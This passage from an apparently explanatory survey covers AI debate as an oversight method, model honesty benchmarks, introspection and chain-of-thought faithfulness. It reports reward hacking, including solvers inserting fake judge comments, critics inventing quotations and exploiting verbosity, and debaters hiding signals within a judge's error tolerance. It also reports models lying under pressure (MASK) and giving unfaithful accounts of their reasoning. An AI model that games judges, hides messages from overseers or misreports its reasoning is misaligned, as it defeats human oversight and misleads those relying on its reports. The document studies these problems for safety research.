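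The paper also shows that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the human judge questions, because any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ judgments to find the error reliably. Obfuscation is therefore a problem for all such protocols, at least for this kind of argument. Some interactive proofs with a single prover avoid such limits by using the inner workings of the verifier's program, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgment.

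### How much the judge has to read

Debates could also fail because judges run out of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict.

Their simplest result concerns circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts this or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes log₂(s) bits for a circuit of s gates, and then its output and two inputs. The total is at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates.

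The same trick works on the judge's own computation. Alice writes out what the judge would have done with the full debate, Bob points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Debate can therefore settle essentially all of PSPACE while the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. The exact class, PSPACE/poly, also allows some fixed advice for each question length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits.

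The count leaves out most of the effort that debates require. Alice still writes a million values, and Bob still has to find the wrong one. The theorem assumes that both have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments. A bit also doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of human time. A judge can read that a gate's output is 1 in a moment, but might need an afternoon to check the last disputed claim in a debate about software, such as the claim that a library behaves differently in the production environment.

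### The judge's standards and the debaters' reasons

The protocols for limited debaters treat human judgment as correct by definition. If a bank's judges thought a postcode was a fair reason to refuse a loan, a debater who defended the refusal for that reason would count as honest and could win. The winning argument would be normatively sound by the judges' standards, but no theorem shows that those standards are good. Irving divides the safety question into whether the human-judged reasoning that debate stands in for is itself safe, and whether training for debate leads to it. If the judges are systematically biased, that reasoning can be unsafe even if training does lead to it. He mentions that many organizations plan to use such methods to oversee automated safety research, where people tend to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

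Debate also rewards arguments that win, whether or not they are the debater's own reasons. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may have to present an argument unlike the reasoning behind its answer. If it relied on a shortcut or an intuition that the judge would not accept, it has to build a longer argument that the judge can follow. That argument may be good, but it is a rationalization, and the judge cannot tell from the debate that it is one.

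Holland and colleagues show that a debater can pursue a hidden aim without giving a wrong answer. Many studies might prove that a vaccine is safe, for example, and an agent defending that claim could cite the ones that flatter a particular manufacturer. In their mathematical example, a debater called Alice reports a probability for each step of a computation, and the judge tolerates small errors. She skews her figures within that tolerance and still wins. Each figure reveals very little, but over many rounds they can add up to a clear signal about something the judge never asked about. Holland and colleagues propose comparing her figures with human judgments across several rounds to expose small errors in the same direction. This leaves her less room to skew them, but it gives the judge more work and does not rule out a hidden message.

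## Debate in experiments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei published the first debate experiments in 2018, in which debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images more accurately. But in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's accuracy on questions about long passages. Results were better when the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that people who judged such debates between humans were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard only one side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without any arguments. But a judge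 who hasn't seen the story can learn from almost any accurate quotation, so part of this gain may come from the text and not from the debate. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested debate without hidden text, and it did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

### Consultancy as a comparison

The 74% in Michael's experiment comes from consultancy, the usual comparison for debate. In consultancy, one person or model argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. Consultancy stands in for training on human approval, where a person judges an answer without an opponent to point out its flaws.

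Consultancy can be too weak a comparison, because in most early experiments the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore be right only half the time, no better than guessing. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an AI judge that believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

In ordinary use, a model chooses which answer to defend. Researchers call experiments that allow this open consultancy, and they are a fairer comparison for debate than experiments that assign the model an answer. If the model chooses correctly 80% of the time, a judge who always accepts its answers will also be right 80% of the time, so debate has to beat that figure to be worthwhile. Open consultancy still doesn't measure how well the judge would have done alone, which matters if the judge already knows some of the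 answers.

### Judges with mistaken beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for their answers before and after a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

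The researchers recruited 507 people across five versions of the experiment, and each took part in only one session. About half began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

People who judged a debate alone were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident. In another version, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests that the debate changed their view of the whole topic, but this was not significantly better than chance.

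The improvement is encouraging, but the judges were still not very accurate. The percentages correspond to 38 of 92 judges being right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few judges, the final 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 68%, so they may have done no better than guessing. The debate group also started ten percentage points below the consultancy group. If that was bad luck, some of its gain would have come from answering a second time, regardless of what was said in the debate.

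Judges' confidence gave some indication of whether their verdicts were right. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of the judges were that confident.

No outside experts verified the statements. The researchers treat it as true, for example, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether it has depends heavily on what counts as an organ.

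In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues ran a similar experiment on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people are likely to have stronger opinions. Carro and colleagues report that debate again did better than consultancy, but that Rahman's human judges improved less than their own. Rahman's judges started out more accurate and had less room to improve, so the smaller improvement isn't good evidence that debate works badly on contested claims.

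### Models as judges

Training a model takes far more verdicts than people could supply, so in practice most judges would be models. Carro and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with eight models as judges. The table shows how six of them did when the researchers gave them no particular starting belief.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
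| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they could learn little from a debate and might be confused by it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84% to 77%.

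To imitate mistaken people, the researchers then instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. With these instructions, debate raised overall accuracy from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one.

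It is unclear how much of this is persuasion. Each model had instructions to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false answer may have been unconvinced, or may just have been following its assigned role. Rahman and colleagues also gave their model judges human-like personas, and those judges were more accurate than people and than models without personas.

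### Juries and judge hacking

In judge hacking, a debater learns to win by exploiting the judge's biases or mistakes instead of by being right. In 2026, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

A jury's diversity matters more than its size. If each juror is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three jurors is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of seven is right 71% of the time. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, a majority vote of seven is right only 29% of the time. A debater that has found such a question and argues for the wrong answer is therefore more likely to win against the jury than against a single judge. If all the jurors make the same mistakes, a jury of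 any size is right only as often as one juror.

Carro and colleagues tested juries of both people and models. For the human juries, they combined answers that people had already given separately. Majority votes were right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% afterwards. Giving confident people more weight raised these figures to 46% and 65%, the highest final accuracy in the human experiments.

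Discussing the debate didn't help people get the right answer. In groups of two to four, 63% of people were right after reading the debate and 62% after discussing it for up to ten minutes. Among people who discussed it with two language models, the share who were right rose from 54% to 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The model juries were mostly copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with a true belief and some with a false one. Juries of seven were not significantly more accurate than juries of three. When jurors had to reach agreement, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, mainly because juries that started with a correct majority abandoned the correct answer.

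In juries of seven copies of the same model, jurors in the minority gave up right answers 17% of the time and wrong answers 9% of the time. In juries of different models, minority jurors gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong answers 28% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed juries also had a range of demographic personas, so the benefit may have come from the personas, the models or both.

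This is some support for diverse juries, but the debaters were untrained and argued for statements the researchers had chosen, so none of these juries faced a debater that had learned to beat them. A debater trained against a mixed jury would learn to exploit mistakes that most jurors share, and models trained on similar text may share quite a few.

### Critics that know more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without hidden texts or assigned positions. A model proposes a solution to a problem and argues for it, and a second copy of the model acts as a critic, who may agree or disagree. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem and the solution, then judges whether the solution is right. The comparison condition, open consultancy, has no critic.

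The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for recognising right solutions and wrong ones. If 80% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of 44%, because its score for recognising wrong solutions is zero.

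The table also shows how often the judge did its own checking, among a sample of the cases in which its verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
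| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The range for the largest Qwen model comes from two versions of the judge's instructions.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to add. The judges in those two pairs also tended to accept the critic's claims without checking them. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, for example, a judge can work through the program with that input, or it can just report that the critic found a fault. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking much less often when it had a critic.

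Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. If the verdicts serve as rewards, this is more useful than rejecting fewer right solutions, because accepting a wrong solution trains the model to produce more like it. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not help judges as much as debate did, so the benefit did not come just from reading more text.

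Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the later exchanges, the judges in the three successful pairs reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. One critique from another model may therefore be enough for a single verdict, and it takes much less computation than a debate. But because the later exchanges rarely changed the verdict, these results provide little evidence about the long exchanges that the theory relies on.

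Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, especially since the critic's advantage and the judge's habit of checking were either both present or both absent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say instead, in a later account that adds mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge*, that the judge must be above a threshold of capability. That threshold can't simply be the share of problems the judge can solve alone, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming tasks and did not. But the puzzles and the programming tasks are very different, so a broader measure of capability might still explain the results.

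### Debate as a training signal

Debate is a training method, but most experiments have used models that weren't trained to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about stories hidden from the judge, and the judge became more accurate. An earlier attempt by Ansh Radhakrishnan had not produced a significant gain. Both times, the researchers assigned each debater its answer, which was wrong half the time. The experiments could therefore show whether training makes debates more informative, but not whether it leads a model to choose better answers.

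*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested the second possibility on mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward. The solver, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a solution, and a critic, the same model with different instructions, could then object to it. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. It gave eight separate verdicts on whether the solver's final answer was right. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training adjusted the model in both roles.

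The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run where the correct answers determined the reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held up |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

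The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers, but this was only two percentage points. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak is really higher than the peak without a critic at 99.9%, but admit that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They had three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one with correct answers.

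The results after the peak matter more in practice. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) likewise found that models not specially trained as judges are easy to exploit when their verdicts on school mathematics are used as rewards.

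A developer who needs a judge doesn't have the correct answers, so she sees only the rising reward and can't tell when accuracy peaks and she should stop training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as they had been at the start, so she would lose much less by training for too long.

Other changes did not have this effect. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. Asking the solver to write in short numbered steps, which should make checking easier, lowered accuracy.

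### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because their length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalizing critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think that without a restriction like this, judge hacking is probably the normal result of debate training. But a critic limited to 100 words may not be able to explain a subtle error, which is the kind a judge most needs help with.

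The limit did not make the critic honest. The researchers usually instructed it to put the truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely later, because conceding lowered its reward. Instead, it learned to point out skipped steps, some of them real gaps, and to quibble over the wording of the problem. Rewards also overrode instructions in the solver. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, it soon learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. This is only weak evidence that debate would correct a model whose learned aim was to mislead, because an instruction is easier to train away than a learned aim.

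When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its chain of thought and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge with a critic. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, but their critics had not learned to bluff, so the solver had much less to reply to.

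Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both can happen together because the solver still gains by being right even if the judge accepts, for example, only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Wells and colleagues mainly to the set-up. Wells and colleagues trained a model that could already solve most of the problems and recognise most of the errors, so they limited its chain of thought to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and did not limit the chain of thought. Their word limit on critiques may matter just as much, because without it their critic also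 dominated the game.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from a critic that stayed fixed while the solver learned. But they cite Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by generating many outputs and keeping the best, and found that improving the critic this way added little. A fixed critic would be simpler to use and could not learn to exploit the judge.

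Designing rewards to fit the theory's assumptions may not be enough to align incentives either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou did this when they trained models to play a version of prover-estimator debate on long reading tasks, and they still report misaligned incentives.

### Questions without known answers

Debate works under fairly similar conditions across these experiments. It helps when a debater can point to something the judge doesn't know but can check, such as a line in a story or an input that breaks a program. It helps little when the judge already knows the facts or takes the critic's word for them. In training, debate also needs rules that stop the critic from winning by writing at length or bluffing.

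A developer can test for these conditions before relying on debate, but she needs problems with known answers to measure whether a critic is better than a judge. The researchers used such problems in almost every experiment so that they could score the judges. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether a plan for an experiment is sound. To use it there, she would have to assume that a critic that is good at finding faults in code is also good at finding them in research plans, and that the judge can still tell real faults from invented ones. Kenton and colleagues warn that without a clear right answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones.

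Scoring by answers also doesn't show whether the arguments improved. The judge in their experiment ruled on the solver's final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could win if the answer was right. Training with a critic made the answers more accurate, but even late in training the solver took unjustified shortcuts in the solutions a user would read.

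## Sincerity, honesty and self-knowledge

A judge who accepts an argument after a debate may have good grounds to believe the answer. But she still doesn't know whether the system that produced the argument believes it, or whether the argument played any part in how the system reached its answer.

### Four properties

A statement is true if it matches the world, sincere if it matches what the speaker believes, and faithful if it accurately describes what caused the output. Honesty is a disposition to be reliably sincere and not to mislead people by leaving things out.

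Suppose a human loan officer refuses an applicant whose debt really is over the bank's limit, and the applicant asks him why.

| What the officer does | True? | Sincere? | Honest? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He says the debt decided it and believes this, but the applicant's accent had put him off | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| He thinks the accent decided it and says "the debt" to hide this, but he is wrong about himself and the debt did decide it | Yes | No | No | Yes |
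| He knows the accent decided it and says only "Your debt is over our limit" | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a loan officer rejects an applicant because of her accent but cites the size of her debt, which he reports accurately. If he believes the debt was his reason, he is confabulating, but he is not being dishonest. If he cites the debt to hide the accent's influence, he is lying, even though what he says about the debt is true. A claim about one's own reasons is true only if it is faithful, that is, if it gives the reasons that produced the decision. A statement about something else, such as the size of a debt, can be true but unfaithful when the listener takes it as the reason.

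Role-play is harder to classify. If a user asks a chatbot to play a Victorian doctor and it recommends bleeding for a fever, the advice is false, and the model would reject it in most other conversations. But it isn't insincere, because neither side treats it as the model's own claim. That would change if a clinic had set up the role and the patient didn't know. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of lying that allows for this, in which a liar makes a statement that differs from what he believes and intends the listener to believe it.

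### Whether a model has beliefs

All this assumes a speaker with beliefs. A language model is trained to continue text of every kind, including text by people who were wrong or lying, and with a suitable prompt it will produce fluent arguments for a claim or for its denial. On one view, it therefore has no beliefs of its own for its statements to match, so it can produce falsehoods but can't lie or be sincere.

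The functional reply is that a belief is whatever a system consistently reports and acts on when nothing pushes it towards a different answer. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked for the capital, and will direct a traveller to Paris if he asks the way to the capital. Ren and colleagues count an answer as a belief if the model gives it without pressure to deceive and answers related questions consistently. In their tests, larger models passed such consistency checks more often.

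If a model gives the same answer to every neutral version of a question but a different one when it has an incentive to, "lie" describes its behaviour well enough for lying to be worth measuring. This doesn't settle whether the model believes anything in the way a person does.

The functional test cannot distinguish a mistake from a lie that a model tells everywhere. If a company trained a chatbot to deny a product's defects in every conversation, the denial would be the chatbot's consistent neutral answer and would count as its belief. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to watch what the chatbot does, for example whether it avoids the product when it chooses parts for a machine that must not fail.

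### The MASK benchmark

MASK applies the functional reply to 1,500 test cases, each about a known fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The researchers ask a model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the question has a yes-or-no answer. They also give the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an official who claims to have almost ended poverty.

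A second model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares the answers. If the answer under pressure differs from the neutral one, the case counts as a lie, whether or not the neutral answer was true. Evasive responses and cases without a consistent belief do not count as lies.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among ten well-known ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. GPT-4o lied in 45%. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. When the researchers labelled 150 cases by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86% of the time. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models lie.

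The benchmark's honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, but it was openly honest in at most 46% of cases, so at least 27 percentage points of its score came from evasion or from having no consistent belief.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more of the facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The second correlation may be partly an artefact, because a model without a consistent belief cannot be counted as lying, and small models are inconsistent more often. Still, the results do not support the hope that models become honest just by becoming more capable.

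Some of the lies in MASK are also closer to ghostwriting than to deceiving the user. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarizes the benchmark as including cases in which the model is told to generate disinformation or to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. A user who requests a false press release isn't deceived by it, although its readers may be. MASK also counts only false statements, so a model that behaved like the officer who mentions only the debt would pass.

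After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues also asked it whether its answer was a lie, wording the question to take the model out of its role. Excluding evasive answers, its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdicts 84% of the time. This supports the benchmark but is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the model could recognise a lie by comparing its earlier statement with what it knows about the subject, without any access to why it made the statement.

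### How Claude said it added 36 and 59

A system with no access to the cause of its answer may still describe that cause sincerely, but it can't know that the description is right. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced which internal components of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, contributed to its answer when it added 36 and 59.

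The model used several routes in parallel. Some components worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, while others calculated. If one route puts the total in the nineties and another shows that it ends in 5, the answer must be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

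The school method is an excellent justification of 95 because anyone can check it and every step is correct, but it isn't a faithful account of how the model got the answer. The explanation may well be sincere, though, because by the functional test the model believes that it carries if it describes carrying whenever someone asks neutrally. In that case, MASK would not classify the explanation as dishonest.

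The model probably learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain carrying, while its own way of adding developed separately in training because it made predictions more accurate. The model may also have taken the question as a request for a method. In that case it wasn't making a claim about itself, but a user couldn't know that.

People can be equally wrong about themselves, as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects were about their own preferences. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of invited responses to research by Anthropic, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare the addition finding with human errors of this kind. They think that people can genuinely introspect, but mostly only on slow, step-by-step thinking. Someone can usually say which steps she took in a long division, but not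 how she recognised a friend's face. They add that there is still little evidence for a similar divide in language models.

### Tests of introspection

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model did after training on the same record of that behaviour. This suggests that the model had information about itself that the record did not contain, although the method worked only on simple tasks. However, a model may predict its answer by starting to work it out, which wouldn't reveal why it gives that answer.

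*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A self-report must be accurate and must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not be able to infer the state by reading its own earlier output. It must also recognise the state in some way before describing it, since an urge to say "love" could produce the sentence "I am thinking about love" without any self-knowledge. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

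To create a state with known content, he recorded a model's activations (the numbers that its layers compute) just before it responded to a request to talk about dust. He then subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represents dust. In a new conversation, he told the model that he might plant a thought in its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it detected anything. The model succeeded only if it reported a thought before mentioning dust, identified dust as the concept, and stayed coherent.

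Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect a thought. Planting concepts did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so it had not simply become more agreeable. In one trial with "ocean" planted, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

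A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), uses a prompt telling the model that half the trials contain a planted thought. Suppose a model in such a test detected a fifth of the planted thoughts and never reported one that wasn't there. In 100 trials, it would answer yes ten times, always correctly, and no 90 times, of which 40 (44%) would be wrong. This ability gives the least support to denials, such as "your postcode played no part", which a refused loan applicant would often want to rely on.

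On a sceptical reading, the model does little more than detect abnormal activity. Lindsey accepts that the mechanism could be shallow and narrow, and that nothing like planted concepts occurs in ordinary use. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the planted concept. When he planted strong random patterns with no known meaning, it reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and he suspects that it made up the content. The model may also make up its descriptions of how a thought felt, since the experiment can confirm only that it noticed something and named it correctly.

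Training may improve self-reports. In 2025 Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to explain their own computations. Such a model might describe what kind of input activates one of its internal features. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Pres, Li and colleagues, treats good self-description as consistency between a model's descriptions of itself and its behavior. If a model predicts that it would refuse one request but not another, it should refuse only the first.

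But a model's description of itself can match its behaviour without identifying the causes. If a lending model refuses people because of their postcode, and most people in that postcode also have high debts, a description that gives debt as the reason will predict the refusals quite well. Training can also change the behaviour to fit the description, which Pres and colleagues see as a route to self-improvement. The description would then be accurate, but the model would not have become any better at introspection.

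### What a model can put into words

Dehaene and colleagues were commenting on Anthropic research that looks inside models for the information they can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. By averaging over 1,000 texts, they calculated which pattern of activations makes the model more likely to produce each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later. The calculation uses a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian, so they call the set of states that combine a few of these patterns the J-space.

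In one test, the model had to think of a sport and name it. It named soccer, but when the researchers replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it named rugby. They then took the model's full representation of a concept, obtained with a method similar to Lindsey's, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

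A model can use information without drawing on the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The model's report and its writing relied on different representations of the language, so a false report could accompany normal behaviour. If a lending system worked this way, a supervisor who asked which facts it was using could get a wrong answer while its decisions stayed the same.

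The results are more encouraging for reasoning in several steps. A model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has must first work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, replacements of this kind changed Sonnet 4.5's answer as predicted in 70% of trials. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the J-space one after another. The model would be accurate if it reported going through 21 and 42, but it might not be able to say how it had added 4 and 17. Self-reports may therefore be more trustworthy about intermediate results than about how the model got from one to the next, much as they are in people.

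The J-space could also help test sincerity, because it offers evidence of what a model takes to be true without asking it. Dehaene and colleagues note that when a model received fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space even though its output did not necessarily mention them. By comparing such words with the model's statements, a developer might catch the chatbot that denies a defect in every conversation.

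One reason for caution is that the method picks out patterns by their effect on the model's words, so changing them changes its reports partly by design. The effects on reasoning are harder to explain this way. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer, and writes in the same set of commentaries that the core claims held up. His tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because his team made errors or because the model was weaker. He expects the method to miss concepts that no single vocabulary item expresses and to produce many false positives, so he would use it to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour rather than to confirm them. Patrick Butlin and colleagues doubt that the J-space is a global workspace in the neuroscientific sense, since the model may have no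 separate modules for it to coordinate, but this matters more for claims about consciousness than for self-reports.

A model can accurately report what is in its J-space and still be wrong about how it got there. Gurnee and colleagues repeated Lindsey's question about planted thoughts, but wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, claiming that it had detected one. The model's most likely next word was "elephant". Nobody had planted that concept, but the word was already prominent in the J-space while the model was reading the question. By answering "elephant", the model would have correctly named a concept that was active in it, but wrongly claimed that the concept had been planted.

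## Whether a chain of thought shows the reasons for an answer

Claude had already answered when it explained how it had added 36 and 59, so it could only reconstruct what it had done. A model writes a chain of thought before its answer and reads it while producing the answer, so the written steps could be the cause of the answer. But the answer could also come from something the steps leave out, and a reader would see much the same text in both cases.

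### What faithfulness requires

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's 2020 definition of a faithful explanation as one that matches the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can observe this process directly, so there is no gold standard to compare an explanation with (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). A complete record of the model's calculations wouldn't help much either. For example, Lucie learned nothing about her mortgage from the record her bank showed her.

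Barez and colleagues therefore don't require a complete record. They call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They split this definition into four conditions, which the table applies to a problem from their paper. The problem asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the answer is 30 cm.

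| Condition | What it requires | A chain that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each stated step affects the answer | The chain works out the third side as 16, but the model adds 13 anyway and answers 30 |
| Causal dependence | The answer depends on the stated reasoning | The model remembers the answer 30 and would give it whatever the chain contained |
| Completeness | The chain leaves out no important cause | The prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model answers 32 without mentioning that line |
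| Procedural soundness | The steps follow the standards of correct reasoning | The chain finds the third side by calculating 5 + 12 − 4 = 13 |

Procedural soundness fits badly with the other three conditions. If a model finds the third side by subtracting 4 from the sum of the legs, a chain that shows this is an accurate account of bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues accept that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. It is clearer to treat soundness as a separate question, because someone looking for a model's mistake needs to see the reasoning it actually used, just as a teacher needs to see a pupil's actual working.

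### Hint tests

Most of the evidence on completeness comes from hint tests. The tester asks a question, records the answer, and asks again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the tester assumes that the cue caused the switch and checks whether the chain admits it. The score is

faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose chain admits the hint) ÷ (all switched answers).

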